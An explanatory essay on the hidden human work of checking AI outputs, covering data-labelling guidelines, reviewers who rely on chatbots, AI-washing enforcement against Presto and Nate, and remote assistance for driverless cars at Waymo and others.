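A careful reviewer can still be marked wrong for disagreeing with the client. Miceli and Posada studied 210 sets of task instructions and interviewed 55 people, including platform workers in Venezuela, staff at an Argentine vendor they call Alamo, and clients. Most of the tasks involved preparing data, though one platform also had people judge search results.

In the instructions given to workers, "accurate" meant matching what the client believed to be true. One set warned that "accurate responses are required. Otherwise you will be banned". A worker called Gonzalo described labelling hateful posts for a client who, he said, would not regard "kick the latinos out" as hateful. A Latino worker would disagree, and the client would mark that worker's answer as an error. A German engineer who ordered such work defined noise in the data as "what doesn't fit your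 guidelines".

Clients have good reasons to want consistency. An accounting program needs either every invoice total to include tax or none of them, whichever each reviewer prefers. But if the client's rule is mistaken, reviewers who follow it all make the same error, and they still pass the test items because the client wrote those answers too. Comparing workers with each other doesn't help either. Workers in Venezuela wrote guides in Spanish that helped their colleagues match the majority, so high agreement could mean that they had read the same guide.

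Workers had few ways to object. At Alamo, their concerns had to pass through several layers of management and rarely reached the client. Juan, a platform worker, lost his account and his unpaid earnings despite a high accuracy score. He believed that asking questions could also get people banned, so he didn't ask why in the platform's chat channel. Clients sometimes noticed gaps in their instructions themselves. One revised its instructions for labelling street scenes to include people lying on benches or the ground, whom the earlier version had left out.

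Some reviewers lack the knowledge or time to judge answers reliably. OnLabor (2023), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that people rating Google's chatbot for as little as $14 an hour had to judge answers about medicine doses and state laws without any background in these subjects or enough time to check. Their guidelines said, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". Google said the ratings were deliberately on a sliding scale to give more precise feedback. That may work for tone or clarity, but whether a dose is safe is a yes-or-no question. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces part of a 2025 Guardian report that describes raters correcting Google's AI on subjects as varied as medicine, architecture and astrophysics.

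### Reviewers who ask a chatbot

A reviewer who is short of time and unfamiliar with the subject can paste the question into a chatbot. Most research on this concerns writing tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that between 33 and 46 percent of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise a scientific abstract. A follow-up study on the platform Prolific, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the figure at about a third. In that study, asking workers directly not to use a chatbot, and showing the text as an image so that they couldn't copy it, cut the estimated share from 27.6 to 15.9 percent.

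These figures are from 2023, when chatbots were much weaker and fewer people used them. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers more recently. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 58 had used them to evaluate the output of models, and 44 had noticed workers using chatbots. The true share is probably higher, since the more experienced researchers noticed it more often and no detection method is reliable. (Nine of the 155 people who answered the survey admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of it.)

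No one knows how often reviewers let a chatbot do the checking. They have the same reason to do it, and *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes private WhatsApp groups where data workers learn tricks such as using AI models to do their work.

A good chatbot may well catch mistakes that a tired person would miss. In the Prolific study, the summaries that appeared to come from chatbots kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones. But they were also much more alike, scoring 45.6 percent on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1 percent for the human summaries. This undermines the majority vote. If each of three reviewers has a one in three chance of asking the same chatbot, and it always gives the same answer, then at least two of them will have asked it on about 26 percent of items, and its answer alone will decide the vote. If the same model also produced the output,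 the company is paying reviewers to pass on that model's assessment of its own output.

### When review does lower error

Even so, Beck and colleagues' workers were much better than no reviewers. Four of the seven figures that counted towards their score were wrong, so accepting everything would have scored 43 percent. The workers scored between 66 and 68 percent, with three screens of instructions and pay of £1.95 for ten tables. The improvement would have been smaller with more accurate software, because the workers would have had fewer mistakes to catch and more correct figures to spoil.

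It is also unclear how common automation bias is among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. In all four without it, experts did realistic tasks. Many of the other nine paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge things they knew little about and had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. This is reassuring about doctors but much less so about outsourced checking, which is often more like the Mechanical Turk experiments.

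Experienced checkers can be much less likely to follow AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent. For very experienced readers it stayed at 63 percent. Each figure rests on only 30 readings, however, and Dratsch's experienced radiologists were clearly susceptible to AI errors. Selection and training may matter outside medicine too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time, versus 9.0 percent for the general public.

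The evidence on whether more time improves checking is mixed. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables, several times what Amazon's reviewers had for a video. Workers who spent longer were more accurate after the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences, but without those adjustments the correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. The same paper cites earlier work showing that people rely more on an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. In Huang and colleagues' model, a tight time limit can make careful checking impossible, no matter how conscientious the worker is.

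Companies can also change the task so that people have to think. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which such interfaces reduced over-reliance, although users liked them less. A reviewer might have to type the invoice total before seeing what the software read. That takes longer, but it gives the company an independent answer to compare with the software's. Huang and colleagues suggest paying for checking that the company can observe, which would change the incentive for the worker who saves a quarter of a cent by looking. According to the radiological society RSNA, Dratsch recommends showing users how probable each output is and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions.

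Holding reviewers accountable is fair only if they can disagree, but there is little evidence on whether letting them disagree reduces errors. The eight clients Miceli and Posada interviewed all said that platforms were cheaper but vendors delivered better quality. They credited teams that stayed together for a whole project and direct contact with project managers, which allowed feedback and further rounds of work. That contact was between clients and managers, so it doesn't show that workers' objections got through. Alamo's managers and team leaders helped write the instructions for its largest customer's work, then answered workers' questions about them. The study didn't measure whether this reduced mistakes. Having someone to ask about unclear rules might help reviewers catch rule errors, of which workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught only 31 percent.

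## Why users do not know, and when silence is deception

The clerk at the building firm doesn't know that a person fixed the invoice, so the clerk can't ask whether that person had clear instructions or enough time. Researchers and journalists often call this work hidden or invisible. Those words cover several situations, and a remedy for one may not help in the others.

### Hidden from whom

Sometimes the user doesn't know that a person is involved. The people whose recordings J. corrected didn't know, and neither did most of the warehouse workers whom reviewers abroad watched on video. *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain* compares supposedly automatic AI to the Wizard of Oz, who turns out to be a man pulling levers behind a curtain.

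Sometimes workers don't know what a task is for. Tubaro and colleagues describe a job that workers on Foule Factory called "motocross". They had to find roads and tracks in photographs and note whether the ground was sand, pebbles or something else. Some thought the client was making a video game, and others thought it was taking a census of racetracks.

Sometimes outsiders can't find out which company is buying the work. A journalist may know that a vendor employs people to grade chatbots' answers but have no way to learn whose chatbots they are.

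People can be unaware of one of these things and know the rest. Julie Desk's customers knew that an operator read every reply. Outlier's raters know they are comparing two answers from a chatbot, but they often don't know who makes it. Even if the maker told its users that people grade the chatbot's answers, the raters would still know the project only by the name Cabbage Patch.

### What keeps the checking out of sight

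Users do not know partly because products show only a finished result. A total that a person corrected looks the same on the clerk's screen as one that the software read properly. The review software probably recorded who changed the figure and when, but the accounting program has no field for that information, so the clerk does not see it.

Presto Automation, a Californian company that sold an ordering system for drive-through restaurants, is a more striking example. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how the system worked. Software turned the customer's spoken order into text. An agent in a place such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order. Software then turned the confirmation into audio and played it to the customer, who had no way of noticing that a person was involved.

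In the University of Oxford's *The hidden cost of AI* (2024), Professor Mark Graham says that someone who drinks coffee or buys shoes probably has some idea of the plantation or sweatshop behind them. But very few people can picture the human labour behind AI, because AI is presented as automated. He thinks AI companies are complicit in this.

The workers could tell people, but many have signed agreements not to. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that the researchers wrote with the African Content Moderators Union, which sent it out through its own network. Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements and 52 mentioned fear of reprisal for speaking up. Respondents were mostly former employees in Kenya, and 78 of the 81 people in the survey were content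 moderators. The results show that such agreements exist and that workers take them seriously, but not what share of invoice checkers have signed one.

Some of this secrecy has a good reason. An invoice contains bank details, and a reviewer shouldn't discuss them with friends. But an agreement can protect customers like the building firm without stopping the reviewer from saying that people check invoices, or which software company pays for it. Keeping those two facts secret mainly benefits the software company.

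### Thirty vendors and five customers

Even a worker who is willing to talk may not know who the client is, because a chain of vendors separates them. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, used media reports, trade union statements and company publications to identify vendors for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Silva counts at least 30 across the five companies in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each.

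Those three figures add up to 48, so at least nine of the 30 vendors must supply at least two of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Knowing that someone works for one of those vendors is therefore not enough to tell whose product they are checking.

The count covers every kind of data work, including labelling, not just output checking. It is probably too low, since SOMO had only public sources. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used for their AI models. When SOMO asked about its findings, Scale AI defended its treatment of workers but did not confirm that Amazon was a customer.

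Any such list also goes out of date quickly. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, which had been earning about 30 percent of its revenue from Google, and said the work would go to "new suppliers". Silva points out that vendors depend on technology companies much more than those companies depend on any one vendor. A vendor that could lose that much revenue has little reason to risk the contract by naming its customer.

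A smaller AI company may not know who does its checking either. Amazon's cloud service lets customers add human review to their software. It has advertised a workforce of over 500,000 contractors through Mechanical Turk, which has since closed. Customers could instead choose a vendor from Amazon's marketplace. Amazon screens these vendors for security and for whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no sign that it also screens them for working conditions.

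Pidoux and colleagues started at the other end of the chain, with the places where people work. They collected information from company websites, but needed union members to tell them where to look, because vendors change their names and conceal what they do. They mapped 17 firms. Ten operate in Africa, across 43 of the continent's 55 countries, mostly for clients in North America and Europe.

Some vendors describe all their work as "call centre services". An employee whose contract says "customer service representative" may also label data and moderate content. Someone who searched job advertisements for AI work would miss these people.

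(The map is better for locations than for headcounts. It gives Majorel Kenya 82,000 employees and Teleperformance Nigeria 410,000, which look like worldwide totals for the parent companies, and it gives a firm called Africashore more than three million.)

### An objection to the word "invisible"

Pidoux and colleagues also argue that calling data workers invisible, or an underclass, can weaken their position. They draw on the philosopher Axel Honneth, who held that people's sense of worth depends partly on how much others esteem their work. The union members who took part in the study object to their working conditions, not to moderating content or labelling data itself, and they want to be recognised as skilled people. The union members on the project's steering committee all have university degrees.

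Descriptions that focus on how hidden and exploited workers are tend to leave out their skills. This is awkward for a union, because its case for better pay rests on those skills. Calling the workers hidden is also slightly inaccurate, since they can be highly visible to their managers. More than half of the respondents worked only on site, and one manager described enforcing a quota of 50 tasks a day.

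The paper isn't quite consistent with its own advice, since it has a section called "Making the Invisible Visible". But the objection is easy to accommodate by writing that customers can't see the work, rather than that the workers are invisible. This is more accurate, and it also raises the question of who arranged it that way.

### Why a company might prefer silence

Tubaro and colleagues found that platforms advertise services such as checking transcripts and rating search results, but keep fairly quiet about their role in checking finished AI products. They suggest this is because customers may feel deceived if they discover that people partly make a supposedly automatic product, and because checking can expose private information. Companies seldom admit to such motives, so this is an interpretation, but the incentive to stay silent is easy to see. A company that announces that people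 listen to recordings will get complaints at once, while one that stays silent will get them only if somebody finds out, though it may then also face a lawsuit, as Apple and Google did.

Owners can also profit from making a company look automatic. Suppose two companies each process a million orders a year and charge $1 per order. Both spend 10 cents an order on software, and one also pays a person 50 cents to enter each order. The automatic company makes a yearly profit of $900,000, and the other makes $400,000. If investors pay ten times yearly profit, the companies are worth $9 million and $4 million. An owner who can make the second company look like the first gains $5 million without changing the product.

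(The gap would probably be wider in practice, because investors pay more for a company that can grow without hiring.)

Building a real AI system is expensive, which adds to the temptation to use people instead. When Tubaro and colleagues wrote their 2020 paper, an image with every pixel marked by a worker cost a few dollars, while a simple category label cost one or two cents. A start-up also needed powerful computers and data scientists, so paying people to do the AI's job could be cheaper.

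The same human involvement can appeal to a different audience. *Lifting the curtain* (Newlands, 2021) describes information about how AI services are produced as a valuable secret that vendors disclose to clients depending on their commercial interests. Julie Desk told customers about its operators because a supervised assistant sounded safer. In January 2022, one Presto executive wrote to another that with humans in the loop, accuracy was no major concern. Publicly, Presto promoted less human involvement. Verdict Foodservice reports that the company launched a version called Pure AI, which worked without humans in the loop and passed an order to the restaurant's staff only when the software couldn't handle it.

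### An argument that silence deceives

None of these causes settles whether a company that keeps its checkers out of sight is doing anything wrong. Many products have features that nobody mentions. The case for calling it deception goes like this:

1. The seller leads buyers to believe that the product runs without people.
2. That belief is false.
3. Whether people are involved matters to a buyer's decision about price, privacy or risk.
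4. So the seller deceives the buyers.

A seller can mislead customers with a false statement, such as "no human ever sees your invoice", or with a half-truth. If a company advertises that its office staff never see an invoice but leaves out the contractors who do, the statement may be accurate, but customers will still wrongly believe that nobody sees their invoices.

Silence alone is harder to judge. Suppose the company sells "invoice software" and says nothing about how it works. A customer who assumes that no people are involved is mistaken, but the company didn't obviously cause the mistake. It becomes partly responsible if it knows that most customers assume this and would object to the truth, because it is then relying on their mistake to make the sale.

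(There is also a question of intent. A reseller who honestly believes that the software is automatic misleads customers without deceiving them, in the ordinary sense of the word.)

### Three products

A voice assistant's terms of use might mention that people may review recordings. If the review happens weeks later, the assistant answers without human help, so a user who believes that software set a timer is right. The user is wrong to believe that nobody will hear the recording, and that mistake matters a great deal for privacy but hardly at all for price.

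Whether the company caused that belief depends on whether an ordinary user would have found out, before speaking to the device, that people might listen. A sentence in the terms is some defence, but few people read the terms, and the company knows it. If the company says on the setup screen that employees and contractors may listen, there is no deception. If the only mention is a vague phrase about processing audio to improve services, a user could read every word and still think that a computer does the processing. In that case the premises hold for the belief about privacy, and the sentence in the terms doesn't help the company much.

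A start-up with no working AI is the easiest case. It has said that its product is automatic, but people do the work, so the first two premises are true. The third is true for investors, since the company's costs will rise with every order. It may be less obviously true for customers, who get what they ordered at the price they agreed to. But if a contractor has to type in a customer's name and address to complete a purchase, the customer has shared those details with a stranger, and might not have done so had they known.

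It is unclear how common such start-ups are. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups across Europe and found evidence of AI that fitted their claims in about 60 percent. As Tubaro and colleagues recount, newspapers reported that the other 40 percent, or about 1,100 companies, did no AI. But some of those companies may have used AI that the reviewers found no evidence of. Those that used none were not necessarily relying on hidden human workers, since many useful products run on ordinary software. The review also doesn't show how many of the 60 percent had people checking the AI's outputs. The assistant that J. corrected was real AI, so a company like its maker would have been counted in that group. The figure is now seven years old, and the industry has changed greatly since.

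The third product is an invoice reader in which people check 2 percent of cases. The seller calls it "automated", which most buyers would accept with so little human checking. Calling it "fully automated" or promising that no person is involved would be false, even if only slightly.

Even a 2 percent review rate is worth disclosing to buyers who care about privacy, though it barely affects the price. At 3 cents a check, the reviewers add 0.06 cents to the average cost of an invoice. But a firm that sends in 20 invoices a month sends 240 a year, and a person will see about five of them. If the checks are random, the chance that nobody sees any is less than 1 percent. A law firm that has promised its clients to keep their documents inside the country would almost certainly break that promise within a year without knowing it.

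Losing the reviewers may also be a risk for buyers. Suppose half of the checked invoices contain mistakes and the reviewers catch nearly all of them. If the vendor supplying the reviewers closed, as Sama has, almost one more invoice in every hundred would be wrong. A buyer who thought the accuracy figure described the software alone would have no warning.

The argument against undisclosed checking is sound for the start-up. For the other two products, it holds only for some beliefs and some buyers, and privacy is usually the strongest ground for it.

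### The reply that checking is normal

Companies make the serious counterargument that human review is normal wherever accuracy matters. Amazon defended Just Walk Out this way, calling its practice "no different than any other AI system that places a high value on accuracy", as quoted in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports*.

Amazon could have made a stronger reply. Newspapers employ proofreaders, and banks have staff who look into odd payments. Neither announces this, and customers don't feel cheated when they learn about it, because the checks are for their benefit. Requiring every company to disclose its reviewers might even lead some to drop the checks and let more errors through.

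Retail Insight Network, a trade publication, reports that many customers felt deceived by Amazon, but says that critics misunderstand how companies make AI, because people have to label the data a model learns from. This is a good answer to people who were shocked by the labelling. It doesn't apply to a worker who corrects a shopper's basket before the receipt goes out, because that worker is helping to run the product.

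The comparison with proofreaders has a weakness too, because readers already know that newspapers have editors. Engineers may consider human checking normal while customers don't know about it, as the customers' anger over Just Walk Out suggests. BI Norwegian Business School, summarising Newlands's research, likewise says many people don't know that contractors listen to recordings from home assistants. The reply would defeat the first premise if buyers expected human review, but at present many of them don't.

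A company that says nothing about its checkers may be able to defend its silence as common practice, but that defense fails if it has falsely said it has none. A company can also leave its checkers unadvertised but answer truthfully when customers ask. That is probably all it owes them if the checkers see no personal data and barely affect the price. If the checkers do see personal data, the company should tell customers beforehand.

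In *The Artificial Intelligence illusion*, Rani and Dhir of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, describe a business model they label "human-in-the-loop (deceptive AI)". One of their examples is a virtual assistant that a company markets as autonomous while people transcribe its audio, check that it understood the user, or schedule meetings it struggles with. They call for more transparency and accountability.

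"Deceptive" describes the way some companies sell human checking better than it describes the checking itself. The word may be fair where a company markets the assistant as autonomous. But Rani and Dhir discuss these assistants together with the people who label training data, and labelling doesn't make a claim of automation false. A car can brake by itself even if thousands of people drew boxes around pedestrians in its training images. People also helped to schedule meetings at Julie Desk, but the company told its customers so.

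### What US authorities have acted on

The legal name for the worst cases is AI washing, which means overstating how much a product uses AI or runs without people. The term comes from "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating environmental claims. In the United States, the SEC and federal prosecutors have brought most of the known cases under ordinary securities law.

The early cases had little to do with hidden workers. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review of the cases, begins with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $225,000 and $175,000 in March 2024 settlements over claims about AI that the SEC found false. The former head of Kubient, an advertising company, went further and invented results for software meant to detect fake views. He was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

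In another 2024 case, against the founder of the recruiting start-up Joonko, the SEC said investors had considered the state of the company's technology important when deciding whether to invest, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*. Lawyers call such a fact material, which is the third premise applied to investors.

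The SEC's order against Presto, dated 14 January 2025, is the clearest official account of hidden human work. Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto filed five documents with the SEC claiming that its system "eliminat[es] human order taking". In the first version of Presto's own technology, a person had to enter every order. In a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023, people entered about 70 percent of orders.

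Presto also reported that at least 95 percent of orders went through without "intervention". Investors naturally took this to mean that no person was involved, but Presto was counting only intervention by the restaurant's own staff. With the first version, 95 orders in 100 could count as free of intervention even though someone in Manila or elsewhere had typed in all 100. Some executives saw the problem at the time, and in January 2023 one complained that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

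That was a slight exaggeration, since software did turn the speech into text. But Presto said it had automated order-taking, and a person did that part. When the company finally disclosed its agents in October 2023, it wrote that they "enter, review, validate and correct orders". Reviewing, validating and correcting are forms of checking, but agents who entered orders were impersonating the software, and at most of the restaurants they entered every order.

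(Even on Presto's own way of counting, the 95 percent was too high. In December 2023 it gave an average of 85 percent across the restaurants that used its technology.)

The SEC had evidence that this mattered. An analyst who covered Presto's shares didn't learn how many orders human workers took until a filing in November 2023, and would have considered the number material to the stock's rating. Presto had raised about $55.5 million from investors around its stock market listing and another $9.5 million in May 2023. It corrected its statements only after learning that the SEC was investigating.

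Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) explains that the SEC ordered the company not to break the rules again but imposed no fine, because of its poor finances and its cooperation. The main provision the SEC used requires only negligence, not intent. It covers false statements and the omission of facts, such as the 95 percent figure, that investors need to avoid being misled by what the company did say. A company that made no claims about automation would be much harder to hold liable under that wording.

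Nate is a more extreme case, though the allegations are so far unproven. The company's app was supposed to buy things from any online shop with a single tap. In April 2025 prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the US Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, he told investors that Nate could complete purchases "without human intervention", except in certain edge cases. Prosecutors say the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines made the purchases by hand.

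If the allegations are true, Saniger also hid this from most of his staff by restricting access to the screen that showed the automation rate and telling employees that it was a trade secret. Quinn Emanuel adds that he allegedly prioritized investors' orders so that they would go smoothly. An investor who tested the app before putting money in would have seen a quick, successful purchase, just as they would have if the AI worked.

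After a news article questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022, Saniger allegedly said that the company relied on humans in the loop only for payment risk, data labelling, training and some edge cases. This closely resembles the reply that human review is normal. An honest company could have said the same thing, so an investor would have needed the automation rate to tell whether Nate's statement was true.

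The SEC filed a civil case on the same day and says in *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) that he raised over $42 million by misleading investors. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and the criminal court scheduled a status conference for 5 November 2026. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first about AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. A verdict would help show how far the law on AI washing reaches.

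A later SEC case, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), instead concerns alleged misstatements about the start-up's projected revenue, valuation and customer demand. Investors have also brought private suits over AI washing, including one against the property company Opendoor, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

Presto and Nate both made explicit claims about automation when people did most or all of the work. Neither case tests how the law treats a product where people review 2 percent of the outputs, or a company that kept quiet about its reviewers. Both cases were also about protecting investors. The order against Presto covers what an analyst would have wanted to know, but not whether a drive-through customer would have wanted to know that someone in another country was reading their food order. A shopper whose address went to a call centre may have a claim under privacy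 or consumer law, but would first have to find out that it was sent there.

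## What regulators can see

Customers can rarely trace who handled their data, so they rely heavily on what officials can find out. The best-documented attempt concerns driverless vehicles. On 3 February 2026, US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that operate or develop them: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The letters contained 14 questions about the people who assist the vehicles remotely (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). All seven companies had replied by late March, although a single senator can't compel a company to answer.

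### What happens when a car asks for help

Motional gave Markey the example of a car that reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls, stops, and sends a description of the scene and a proposed plan to an agent in Las Vegas. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it finds no safety risk.

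At Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, software matches each request with a free agent certified for that type of question, so agents don't watch particular cars. The agent usually answers within seconds and returns to the pool. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as whether a car is clean or whether someone is still in it. Answering these presumably means looking inside the car, whereas Motional's agents can see only what the exterior cameras and sensors pick up.

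An agent who approves a car's plan is checking it live, but one who draws a different path is doing part of the job itself, much like a Julie Desk operator who deleted a draft and wrote a new reply.

The companies care more about the distinction between advice and control. SAE International, an engineering body, calls the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road the "dynamic driving task". A remote driver does this work from a distance, while a remote assistant only supplies information or advice, and the car's software determines how to use it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, compares Aurora's assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

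Tesla is the main exception. As a last resort, its staff can take direct control of a car that is nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained US team move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but told Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

### What the companies answered

Markey published the results at the end of March. The table combines the companies' letters with follow-up answers from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The delay is the time in milliseconds that a signal takes to travel one way between car and assistant.

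| Company | Where assistants work | Driving licence | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 (worst case 500) |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US | not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
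| Zoox | United States | US | worst case 333 |

Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad. About half of its agents work in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo oversees them through vendors, which makes them outsourced checkers in the strict sense. They need a Philippine licence, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them on American road rules. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, and Markey, a Democrat, had both raised concerns about the arrangement.

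Markey's office stresses the delay, pointing out that Waymo's signals take two-thirds longer to travel abroad. That would matter for remote driving, which research suggests becomes dangerous at a delay of about 300 milliseconds. It matters much less for advice, because the longer distance adds 0.2 seconds to a round trip, while the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer. The licence seems a more serious concern, because an agent who doesn't know a local rule will give the wrong answer however fast the connection is.

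No company answered Markey's question about how often vehicles request help, per mile or per trip, and how often a person's input changes the driving plan. Aurora replied that the frequency varies. May Mobility wrote that its numbers weren't comparable with other companies' and could mislead. Tesla skipped the question and later referred to trade secrets. Waymo also claimed trade secrecy, and added that the raw number of requests was "not material" to understanding how well its cars drive.

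Motional came closest to an answer. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 about 6 percent did. This may be a large improvement, but the percentages don't show whether the number of these interactions fell. If Motional's cars asked for help 100 times in one month of 2022 and 2,000 times in a month of 2026, requests about obstacles would have risen from 90 to 120.

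### Seventy agents and 400,000 rides

Waymo did release some figures that set a limit. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, 3,000 vehicles, and over 400,000 rides and four million miles a week. Seventy agents around the clock provide

70 × 24 × 7 × 60 = 705,600 minutes

of work a week. Dividing by 400,000 rides gives about 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride. This is a maximum, because it assumes that every agent is busy every minute and that all the work concerns driving.

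Waymo's cars cover about ten miles for each ride, including the miles they drive empty. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that takes half an hour. Given the limit, agents can be attending to a car for at most 6 percent of the time it is moving, so workers in the Philippines can't be secretly driving the fleet.

But Waymo's published figures can't show how often cars ask for help, because they are compatible with very different rates. Suppose each answer takes an agent 20 seconds. Agents could give more than five answers per ride if they were constantly busy, about 1.3 if they were busy a quarter of the time, and about one every four rides if they were busy 5 percent of the time. The number of requests could be higher than the number of answers, since Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

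The figures also don't show how much the help matters. If just one ride in 100 needed an answer before the car could move again, 4,000 rides a week would get stuck without the agents.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and the agents who assist Waymo's cars couldn't keep up. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service about an hour later.

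Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic. It first claimed the number was confidential, then released it voluntarily but maintained that its quarterly reports were confidential.

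In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that what a car does while it waits for an answer affects how automated it really is. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place, it fits the definition of level 4, the industry's term for a vehicle that needs no human fallback within its operating area. A car that simply pauses in a traffic lane is much harder to classify as level 4.

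### When the advice is wrong

Waymo argues in its defence that its agents only advise the car, which controls the driving, can reject a suggestion, and handles emergencies without waiting for anyone. In its letter to Markey, the company describes a car that delayed taking an agent's suggested route because it had detected an approaching cyclist. Waymo also had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit the programme in 2025 against an industry standard for remote assistance.

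Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). This is good evidence that the cars and agents are safe together, but it doesn't show how safe the cars would be with fewer or less careful agents.

The newsletter Changing Lanes argues that remote assistance shouldn't be controversial, because taxi drivers also radio their dispatchers when they are unsure. It adds that Waymo never hid the practice and that people just weren't paying attention. Waymo did publish an explanation with videos in 2024. A letter of 31 March from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) partly agrees with the newsletter's view, calling remote operators "not inherently unsafe" and possibly an important backup.

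All the companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has described a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US licence and whether the picture was out of date, but the answers aren't known.

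Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks such cases undermine the distinction between advice and control. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, imagines a shuttle that steers itself along a fixed line, so that its driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights. He then changes one thing at a time:

- The driver moves to a remote office and watches a video feed.
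- Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
- The shuttle learns to handle most lights alone, and asks the person only when it can't tell whether a light is red or green.
- The buttons now feed into a machine-learning system, which has learned to move when someone presses "go".
- The company changes the person's job title from remote operator to remote assistant.

Koopman starts with a case in which someone presses "go" at a red light and is clearly responsible for the crash. The case then changes step by step, but Koopman can't find a step at which that person stops being responsible, and the last step changes only the company's description. At a Senate hearing in February, Waymo called an assistant's information "just one additional input". Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal has been just one computer input among many for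 decades.

Koopman is mainly concerned with who pays after a crash. In the United States, a victim can sue a careless driver, and often the driver's employer, for negligence. If only a machine was driving, the victim has to show that the product was defective, and that kind of case is more expensive and harder to win. Koopman therefore wants a driver's duty of care to apply to anyone whose advice is likely to change a car's behaviour in a way that affects safety.

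His argument is stronger when the advice is a suggested path, because the car can check the path against what its sensors detect, as Waymo's did with the cyclist. But if a car asks what colour a light is, it has already failed to work that out and has little basis for rejecting the answer. The remote operator then in effect makes the decision. In January 2024, according to a report that Koopman cites, a Waymo car went through a red light after an incorrect command from a remote operator. A moped rider fell, apparently reacting to the car, though no injuries were reported.

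### What US regulators have done

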